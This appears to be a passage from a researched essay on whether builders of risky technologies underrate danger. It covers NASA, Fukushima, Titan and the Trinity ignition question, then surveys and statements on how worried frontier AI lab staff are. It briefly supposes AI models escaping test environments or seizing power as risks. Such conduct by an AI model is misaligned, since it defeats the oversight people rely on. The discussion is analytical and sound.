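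This resembles what Bénabou and Tirole call strategic ignorance, and it fits Witte's idea that people manage their fear when they think they can't reduce the danger. NASA's managers had not checked whether they could do anything about the damage. The board later concluded that NASA might have been able to send the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew, at considerable risk, if it had discovered the damage early enough.

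Still, Hale was recalling a private conversation ten years later, and his colleague was talking about sparing the astronauts dread, not about sparing himself. A manager who sincerely believed that foam couldn't do serious harm would also have seen little point in asking for pictures. Managers did pass up information that might have saved the crew. That they did so to avoid distress is a guess, although a better-supported one than for Challenger.

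### Fukushima and the safety myth

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded most of the plant's emergency generators and electrical equipment. Without power the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for a tsunami of only about 6 meters.

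TEPCO had seen a much higher estimate three years earlier. In 2002, a government research body had warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the deep trench off Japan's east coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had this scenario calculated for Fukushima and got a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters. They presented the result to the executive in charge, who decided that July to ask Japan's society of civil engineers to study the question before the company did anything. One of the engineers later testified that the decision left him deflated, because he had expected to go ahead with protective measures. In 2009, a seismologist told a government panel that it should also consider a huge tsunami that had struck the region in the year 869. TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-meter figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

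It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 warning, and no tsunami of that kind was on record for that part of the trench. Japan's courts have also disagreed. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered former executives to pay TEPCO enormous damages for failing to act, but a higher court overturned this in 2025. That year, the Supreme Court also upheld the acquittal of two executives in a criminal case. But TEPCO could have taken smaller precautions than building a giant seawall while it waited for the study, such as making the rooms that held the generators and switchgear more watertight. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noted in its 2015 report on the accident that the company had taken no interim measures.

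The inquiries linked this decision to a wider belief, known as the "safety myth," that Japanese nuclear plants could not have a severe accident. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission (2012) concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented." It said that the regulator had grown too close to the companies it regulated, and that TEPCO resisted new rules because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. The IAEA's director general wrote in 2015 that people in Japan had widely assumed an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable." Plant operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

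TEPCO itself gave the most direct evidence of a motive. In a reform plan published in March 2013, it admitted that it had feared new safety measures would alarm the public and imply that its existing plants were unsafe. Its past assurances had created this problem. Adding a floodgate looks like an admission of error if a company has promised that its plant is completely safe, but not if it has described the plant's risk as acceptable.

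This is an admission of anxiety about the public's reaction, not about a tsunami. Executives can fear alarming the neighbors while privately knowing that the plant is vulnerable, and then their reassurance is for other people. It may become self-reassurance if they repeat the claim until they believe it, as Bénabou and Tirole suggest can happen. According to TEPCO's plan, the company had also come to think of safety as already achieved, which suggests that at least some managers believed the plant was safe.

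The admission has its own weaknesses as evidence. TEPCO wrote it after the government had taken control of the company, when new leaders had good reason to criticize the old ones and to sound contrite. The plan also describes the organization's attitudes over many years, not what the executive who postponed action in July 2008 was thinking. He may simply have doubted the estimate.

### Titan and the warnings about its hull

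In the shuttle and Fukushima cases, most of the people who accepted the risk did not face it themselves. Stockton Rush, who ran OceanGate, accepted the risk and also faced it. His company built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down. He was piloting Titan on June 18, 2023, when the hull imploded and killed him and the four others aboard.

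Submersibles that dive this deep usually have a spherical hull made of steel or titanium. Titan's hull was a carbon-fiber cylinder with titanium ends, and no outside body had certified it. Rush believed the design was strong enough. He also believed that if the hull began to fail, its sensors would give the pilot enough warning to return to the surface.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) documents that people had disputed both beliefs for years. In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, listed 26 components of the first Titan that needed correction or further attention. He argued for more testing of the hull before anyone dived in it. Rush met him the next day and recorded the two-hour conversation. Rush said that Lochridge's idea of the correct approach was "fundamentally opposite" to his own, and OceanGate fired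 Lochridge four days later. More than 20 people in the submersible industry then signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety standards.

In April 2019, an experienced submersible owner joined Rush on a deep dive and heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He warned Rush afterward that the hull might have a defect that was getting worse. Rush planned up to five more dives to collect data. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trips to the Titanic, and in May a pilot found a crack about four feet long inside the hull. OceanGate fired the director in July and later built a second hull.

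OceanGate did not test Titan's second hull enough to know how long it would last. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, reports that two one-third scale models had collapsed at pressures equivalent to 3,000 and 3,300 meters, both less than the Titanic's depth. OceanGate then changed how it made the hull but built no scale models with the new method. It pressure-tested the full-size hull four times. Normal practice would have been hundreds or possibly thousands of tests, because repeated dives can weaken a hull that easily survives the first few.

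Titan's successful dives were especially misleading because each one left the hull weaker, even though a safe return showed that it had been strong enough that day. The Canadian investigators calculated that if the whole hull was as weak as their weakest sample, it could already have used up more than 82% of its life before the last dive.

The clearest warning came on July 15, 2022, at the end of Titan's 80th dive. As the submersible neared the surface, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. Five of Titan's eight acoustic sensors recorded a large spike. The other three recorded almost nothing and were probably broken. Until then, the strain on the hull had risen steadily with depth. On the next three dives, it did so only in deeper water, probably because some of the carbon-fiber layers had separated and didn't act as one piece until deep water pressed them together.

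OceanGate had all the data it needed to see this change. Its director of engineering at the time noticed that a few readings had shifted and told Rush. But the company plotted strain against time, which hid a pattern that was obvious when investigators plotted the same readings against depth. Rush decided that the submersible had merely shifted in its frame. He ordered no further investigation, and nobody removed the lining that covered the inside of the hull.

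The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concludes that OceanGate needed to take Titan out of service immediately after dive 80, but did not realize this because its analysis was flawed. The Canadian board was more cautious. It said nobody could tell whether the bang had caused the change in the readings, because nobody had properly inspected the hull afterward.

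### What it means that the builder was aboard

Rush did deceive people. After the crack ended OceanGate's plans for 2019, the company told customers it had lost its support ship and didn't mention the crack. It also counted 49 dives by the scrapped first hull in the total it advertised for Titan. The second hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before it started taking passengers to the Titanic.

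Rush was much more likely to have been sincere than lying when he said the hull was safe. A person who expects a hull to fail does not normally get into it, and Rush did so repeatedly. In December 2018 he took the first hull down to 3,939 meters alone, with no passengers to impress. He may instead have known the danger was considerable and accepted it, as test pilots and mountaineers do. OceanGate's passenger waivers called Titan "experimental" and mentioned death among the risks. But Rush also told people that the sensors would give ample warning of a failure, and a man who believed that could consider the design experimental and still expect to come back.

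Rush's presence on board fits poorly with Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which denial is most attractive to people who lose little by being wrong, because he stood to lose his life. The model could still fit if he had more reason to avoid the truth than most builders. He had advanced the company $1.85 million of his own money in the year before the disaster, and OceanGate was so short of cash that it asked employees to go without pay for a while. Taking the bang seriously could have meant scrapping a second hull, and possibly the end of the company.

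Several of Rush's decisions look like attempts to protect a belief. He accepted a harmless explanation for the bang with very little evidence, while people who questioned the hull had to argue with him and sometimes lost their jobs. A former director of engineering testified that Rush was "totally against" giving the warning system an audible alarm. When the last director of engineering left in early 2023, Rush did not replace him. The US Coast Guard pointed out that this removed the one person who might have blocked that year's dives, as the first director had in 2019.

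The same decisions also have more ordinary explanations. Rush had no expertise in carbon-fiber structures, so he may not have understood what the readings meant, and a company that can't pay its staff has trouble hiring engineers. The Canadian board judged that groupthink and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, had probably influenced how OceanGate managed risk. People can show confirmation bias without wanting a particular answer. The Coast Guard blamed financial pressure and overconfidence. It could not settle the key question of why OceanGate did not act on the readings from 2022, and said only that the company had "either not reviewed, misunderstood, or willfully ignored" them.

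Rush cannot be asked whether he was ever afraid of the hull, and none of these investigators reported that he was. The record would probably look much the same whether he talked himself out of his fear or never felt any and was confident because of pride, money or ignorance.

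## Was anxiety the cause, or do other explanations fit better?

Builders who have talked themselves out of a fear can give the same low estimate of a danger as builders who never felt it. At least four other causes could lower an estimate: money and schedule pressure, gradual normalization of the danger, the selection of optimists, and ordinary error under uncertainty. To tell these causes apart, an investigator has to ask who is too optimistic, when, and what changes their minds.

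| Explanation | Who is too optimistic | When | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of anxiety | People who dread the outcome and can do little about it | When the evidence is ambiguous and the wait is long | Clearer evidence, or a way to reduce the danger |
| Money and schedule pressure | People whose pay, budget or deadline depends on going ahead | When a deadline is near or funds are short | Giving the decision to people who gain nothing either way |
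| Gradual normalization | Anyone who has seen the warning sign come and go | After a run of successes | Comparing each result with the original standard |
| Selection of optimists | People who chose to build, but not those who declined | From the start | Counting the estimates of those who declined |
| Ordinary error | Anyone, but about as many people are too worried | When data are scarce | More data, or someone pointing out the mistake |

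Anxiety and money are hard to separate as causes of optimism because the same people often have both motives, so the most useful cases are people who have only one. A retired engineer who lives next to the plant and owns no shares has plenty to fear but no profit to gain, while an investor on another continent is in the opposite position. If the engineer is too optimistic and the investor isn't, fear is the more likely cause.

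Ordinary error could explain why builders are too calm. Even if the people who considered a project were too worried as often as too calm, those who were too calm may have been more likely to go ahead with it.

### Ten honest teams

Suppose ten teams are each considering building the same kind of system, which has a 10% risk of serious failure. Their estimates of that risk are 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%. The average is 10%, so the teams as a group are unbiased. Each will build only if its estimate is below 6%.

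The teams that estimate the risk at 1%, 3% and 5% go ahead and build. Their average estimate is 3%, less than a third of the true risk, though nobody has deceived themselves. Together they expect about a 9% chance that at least one of their three systems will fail, when the real chance is about 27%. If one does fail, an inquiry will find a builder with a very low estimate and several outsiders who thought the project too dangerous.

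*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes a similar problem, in which any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the step's value with a random error that averages zero. If the step is harmful, and the harm equals one standard deviation of these errors, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction.

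Each agent can correct for this by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate should be before it acts, assuming that good and bad projects are equally common and that errors are as large as the typical differences between projects. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and to one standard deviation with four. More simply, the ten teams could share their estimates. They would see that the average was 10%, and none of them would build. This assumes that their information is equally good. If the three optimistic teams have run better tests than the rest, they may be right.

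Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who acted alone have often done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. But the concession is a reason not to defer to the group, and the builders in the example would still be too optimistic. Selection can also favor pessimism. If the ten teams were reviewers of one project, each with a veto, the most pessimistic reviewer, at 19%, would decide.

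Selection can mislead a single engineer too. Suppose she compares four designs that each have a 10% risk of failure, and honestly estimates their risks at 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. She will choose the design she rates at 4%, and so will be too optimistic about the one she works on. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that this happens to rational people who start with different beliefs. The same mechanism leads them to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. An engineer who blames a failed test on the equipment may therefore seem to be protecting herself when she is not.

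As with the toxicologists, researchers could separate selection from self-reassurance by recording people's risk estimates before and after they commit to a project. Selection alone would make builders' estimates low from the start, while self-reassurance would lower them after the commitment, even without new evidence.

### How well each explanation fits the disasters

Gradual normalization fits the shuttle best. NASA's standards slipped after successful flights, and engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had gone along with the lower standards. Selection can't easily explain why a standard changes while the same people are applying it.

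Normalization fits Fukushima less well, because the estimate of a 15.7-meter tsunami reached TEPCO's executive all at once. Commercial pressure is a better explanation, since the company admitted that it feared alarming the public. But seismologists disagreed about the scenario, so the executive may also have made an honest error.

Selection helps explain how Titan came to exist, since Stockton Rush trusted carbon fiber and people who didn't were less likely to build with it. He then fired people who questioned the hull, which made his company more optimistic without changing anyone's mind. But selection doesn't explain why he believed the loud bang in 2022 had a harmless cause.

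People also made ordinary errors. Even the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch overlooked the flights without damage, and OceanGate's choice of graph may have been a similar mistake.

The best evidence for anxiety is the NASA manager's remark about not wanting to know of damage to Columbia, but even that was about the astronauts' dread rather than the builders'. Each of the disasters can be explained without anxiety. But private dread, unlike budgets and deadlines, usually leaves no documents, so the lack of recorded fear is only weak evidence that builders felt none.

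More than one explanation can apply to the same accident. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of a reactor core melted. The operators saw contradictory readings and had no training for that combination of faults, so their mistakes that day were largely errors made under uncertainty. But Barkett and colleagues also blame the practice of handling minor faults with informal workarounds, which had become normal over the years.

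### What a record of failures leaves out

Hindsight can make an honest misjudgment look like a refusal to see the danger. Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the warning that mattered, but the people involved had to distinguish it from others that came to nothing.

Studying only disasters also weakens the evidence, as it did for Janis's theory of groupthink. Suppose that teams on 90% of complex projects accept some recurring fault. Investigators would then find an accepted fault in about 90% of disasters, even if accepting such faults did no harm.

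Accident records also contain a biased sample of risk estimates. A team that overestimates a risk may cancel a safe project, and nobody investigates the cancellation. In the example of the ten teams, only the three most optimistic could appear in an accident record. Even if the errors were balanced across all the teams, the estimates in that record would look optimistic.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cases because the failures were well documented, and that these cases can't show how often normalization ends in failure. They suggest a partial test that doesn't require a disaster, using AI labs' revisions to their published safety policies. The revisions should follow new safety information if the labs are learning, and competitors' moves if standards are slipping. Commercial pressure would also produce the second pattern, so the test could show that standards were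 slipping without showing why.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Builders have sometimes faced a terrifying possibility and judged it correctly. In 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley to discuss designing an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion's heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later headed the laboratory's theoretical division, did a calculation and found the idea "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

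Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test, Trinity. The physicists may not have used exactly the same reasoning before the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the calculation in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it. Each fusion of two nitrogen nuclei could release up to 17.7 million electron volts, but electrons in the hot air would give off X-rays, which would carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature the physicists considered, although the margin narrowed as the air got hotter.

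Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger in their report wherever they were unsure. Experiments in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than they had assumed. These measurements are much better evidence that the physicists were right than the planet's survival is, because nobody would have been left to study the case if they had been wrong.

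The report still allowed a remote possibility of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way and called for further work. Bethe (1946) told the public that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", but added that scientists would have to check any improved bomb before testing it.

The physicists were anxious. Shortly before the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's "frayed nerves", according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). The flash lasted so long that James Conant, a senior administrator on the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

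The calculation is well documented, but the odds people later quoted are not. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday magazine, reporting that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Some later accounts garbled this figure. Horgan's gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

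Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no such probability and no result from which to derive one. Bethe at first blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton, and insisted that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. He later told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton must have made the number up "off the top of his head". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of her quotations closely match his 1956 memoir. But Kent infers that Compton probably did give Buck the number, since he apparently never corrected her account.

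If he did, there is good reason to distrust his estimate, because it was just below his own limit and no known calculation supports it. That doubt doesn't extend to the physics, which didn't depend on the estimate.

The physicists' success suggests that fear does little harm to judgment when people can calculate an answer and use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. This fits Engelmann and colleagues' finding that wishful thinking is weaker when evidence is clear. But few questions about new technologies are this easy to resolve, and a single success can't show how often builders get such questions right.

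Physicists were less careful with a similar question around 1999, when two groups assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could destroy the Earth. Both had strong theoretical reasons to think it couldn't, and both used astronomical evidence to put an upper limit on the risk. Kent found that one group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The other calculated a limit of 1 in 50 million for ten years of operation, and said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, so the limit would allow about a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed.

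The first group quickly removed its reassuring language after Kent objected, which is consistent with an ordinary mistake, and Kent himself suspected confusion. But both groups' mistakes made the experiment sound safer, and as of April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

### If motives can explain any belief

Critics of this line of argument say that motivated reasoning can explain any belief. It can explain a builder's calm by her wish to protect her salary or peace of mind, and an outsider's alarm by the reputation he has staked on a catastrophe or by the alarm of his friends. The same argument works just as well for nuclear war or climate change. Because the theory fits calm and alarm equally well, it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

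The critics' objection holds when people infer the motive from the belief itself. A motive also doesn't show that a belief is false. Bethe, for example, had good reason to want the bomb to be safe to test, and he was correct that it was.

The best reply is to identify the motive independently and then predict which way it will bias people's beliefs. Researchers did this in the shock experiment by choosing which tilt was dangerous. The theory could have failed this test, and its later prediction about larger losses was wrong.

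Outside the laboratory, researchers can compare insiders who have similar training and evidence but different stakes. The low estimate from the builders of the shuttle's engines is suggestive, but they may have used different data or methods from NASA's engineers. It would be more informative to see someone's stake change for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a reorganization moves half of a lab's reviewers to another product. If the reviewers who moved raise their estimates of the old product's risk, those who stayed don't, and nobody has seen new test results, then having a stake in the product was probably holding the estimates down.

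Even this wouldn't separate fear from money. To do that, a lab could pay all its reviewers the same whatever they concluded about a filter, and add a second safeguard that would catch most of the filter's failures. Before the reviewers estimated how likely the filter was to fail, the lab would tell a random half of them about the safeguard. Those reviewers would have less to fear from a failure. If people lower their estimates to relieve anxiety, the reviewers who know about the safeguard should judge the filter itself *more* likely to fail than the others do.

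## How worried are the people who build frontier AI?

Many people who build frontier AI say they are afraid. In September 2026, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Any theory that builders stay calm by denying the danger has to explain statements like this. But it is hard to tell how common such fear is, because surveys, signed statements and anonymous reports each draw on different people, and none is a random sample of lab staff.

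### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 2,778 researchers took part and 1,321 answered this version of the question. The median answer was 5%, but some people gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

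About 20,000 researchers were invited to take the survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined because he thought the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the audience at a public Harvard event answered almost the same question, the median was between 40% and 60%.

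AI researchers sound much less worried about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. In 2024, a team at University College London asked them, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common. These results are consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which she may think is nearly certain.

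Researchers in industry and in universities mentioned existential risk equally often. They differed more on questions that touched on companies' interests. In the same survey, 25% of those in industry thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, according to Tech Brew (2025). Academics were closer to the public, and even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission first. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, conducted in 2024 and published in 2025, about 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about 40% at private companies. As with the toxicologists, these gaps could come from motive, self-selection or knowledge.

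Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried about a catastrophe. About 10% of the 1,090 emails sent out got a response. Ignorance may have kept these experts calm, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

### More hopeful than the public, and more worried

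The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events). The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so they are not all builders. The table combines results from two surveys in spring 2026, which the institute published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

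| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance, by 2050, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The experts expected both more good and more harm from AI than the public did, whereas a simple optimism bias would have led them to expect more good and less harm. The superforecasters expected even more of both than the experts, although most of them had no career in AI to protect. The experts' hopefulness therefore doesn't need to be explained by their stake in the technology.

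The panel also estimated the chance of a much larger catastrophe by 2100, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

Someone who underestimates progress will therefore tend to underestimate the danger too. Suppose an expert accepts both of those figures, considers only those two scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her overall estimate of the risk is 3.6%. If she should have given rapid progress a 60% chance, her estimate should be 6.8%. Her estimate is about half what it should be, even though she has made no mistake about how dangerous any particular system would be.

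*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had previously underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, including a test of competition mathematics. The spring 2026 forecasts may also be too low. Respondents forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the testing organization METR reported a result of 3.1 hours.

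These errors are weak evidence of self-reassurance. Expecting slow progress might comfort someone who fears AI, but it would disappoint someone whose shares depend on AI succeeding. The superforecasters made the same mistake, though they had less reason than the experts to want slow or fast progress.

### What builders say under their own names

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He had worked on training AI models for three years, mostly at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no other company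 to do it responsibly.

Two of his colleagues supported him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post and one by Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Some news reports wrongly gave Hubinger's figure as *under* 10%.

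Executives have expressed fear too. In April 2026, after two attacks on his home, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Axios' *We've been warned* (2026). In July, employees of several labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on July 28 has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The signatures show that worry extends well beyond a few dissidents, but not what share of employees are worried, because the letter recorded only those who agreed with it.

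These statements are strong evidence against the idea that builders generally deny the danger. Selection may partly explain their worry, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and the company has attracted people who were already worried. In the earlier example, selection worked the other way, because only the optimists chose to build.

But a builder can fear AI in general and still be too calm about the model she is about to release. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Hubinger soon clarified that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present systems had little chance of seizing power. His 10% was about future systems. That may be entirely correct, but his fear of future systems is little evidence of whether Anthropic's staff judge their current models accurately.

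A stated probability can also be partly a figure of speech. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. NASA's analysts later calculated about the same risk for the shuttle's first flights, and the shuttle carried only volunteers.

### What they say anonymously

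On September 22, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on anxiety and burnout among people who develop AI or test its safety. According to a summary by Lee Won-ji (2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had taken leave or received counseling for psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the intense work of testing models before release and the speed at which AI was improving and spreading.

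The institute's staff are a useful comparison for builders because they see advanced models but don't profit from selling them. Their distress suggests that the evidence itself can be frightening, and that the fear at the labs isn't just a pose for investors. But exhausting deadlines can make people ill in any job, and a few cases of leave don't show that stress was unusually common there. People can also be distressed without judging a risk to be high.

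*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

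OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. In their replies, neither company disputed that employees are worried.

Anonymous sources can speak more freely, but readers can't judge how typical they are. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. People who talk to reporters are probably more worried, or angrier with management, than their colleagues, but some worried employees may be afraid to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI let go two safety researchers and a program manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside testing group, according to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive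 information* (Constantin, 2026). The three warned that their dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns.

### Are executives less worried than their staff?

The reports conflict on how worried senior staff are. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Coxon thought that executives and senior researchers softened their language in public and expressed more fear in private. But several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

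All of them could be right if they meant different people or different risks. Marks may have been thinking mainly of senior researchers, who read test results themselves, while Mills's sources were complaining about executives. An executive might also put the chance of extinction at 15% and still believe the next release is safe.

Staff may also be inferring executives' beliefs from their decisions. Suppose an executive approves a release that the safety team opposed. The team may conclude that she doesn't understand the risk, when in fact she agrees with the team's estimate but gives more weight to losing customers to a rival. More test results would not resolve the disagreement, because it would be about priorities.

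If executives do estimate the risks lower, that would fit MacKenzie's certainty trough and the gap at NASA. It would fit less well with Bénabou's prediction that subordinates adopt a leader's denial, since Mills's sources were not reassured.

A simple survey could largely settle whether a lab's executives and technical staff differ in how worried they are. The lab would give both groups the same test report, then privately ask each person how likely one specific event is, such as the model escaping its test environment within six months. It would ask separately how high a risk they would accept. Until a lab does this, the only evidence for a gap is what some employees think other employees believe.

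### "Somebody else would have"

A person who keeps doing work she thinks may kill everyone has a conflict to resolve. She could lower her estimate of the danger or, if the evidence makes that hard to defend, change what she believes about her own part in it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its risks. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

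This argument has some force. If another researcher would have made the same discovery in the same month and used it in the same way, Hinton's work made no difference to the danger. But a replacement is rarely that exact. Few researchers worked on neural networks during the decades when they were unfashionable, so Hinton was harder to replace than most. Even tiny differences matter when the danger is large enough. If one researcher's resignation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people from 10% to 9.999%, it would save 80,000 lives on average.

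The excuse of being replaceable also fails when everyone uses it, because a lab that may be able to replace any one engineer tomorrow could not replace a thousand. A petition or strike might therefore achieve something that a single resignation can't.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't make the technology safer. It relieves guilt without lowering people's estimate of the risk, so it is not self-reassurance in the sense used here. It could still lead to self-reassurance if people who feel powerless stop paying attention to warnings. Hinton called it an "excuse", which suggests that it hadn't fully convinced him, and he went on to warn people about the danger.

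Some current lab researchers think similarly. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews them off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that their reasons for building AI include techno-determinism, the belief that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Others hope AI will benefit humanity, or want to secure their own futures in case it leaves most people in a "permanent underclass". In the University College London survey, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. The belief may comfort them, but people who expect AI to be very useful also have good reason to think someone will build it.

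Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, described something closer to self-reassurance. In a 2023 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he said it was hard on a researcher's ego to accept that decades of work might endanger humanity. "I didn't want to think too much about it," he said of his own earlier attitude, and he suspected the same of others.

Bengio's admission is rare first-hand testimony, and he had little to gain by making it. Still, he was looking back after changing his mind, and people often can't tell what caused their past beliefs. He also had an ordinary reason not to worry, because until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 he thought human-level AI was much further away. He mainly described a wish to feel good about his work, which is closer to cognitive dissonance than to dread of a catastrophe.

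### The argument that a careful lab should lead

Many builders defend their work by arguing that someone is going to build superintelligence, so it should be the most careful company. Sam Altman made a similar argument in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later became public in a lawsuit. He suggested that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The two founded OpenAI with others that year, and some of its employees later left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough.

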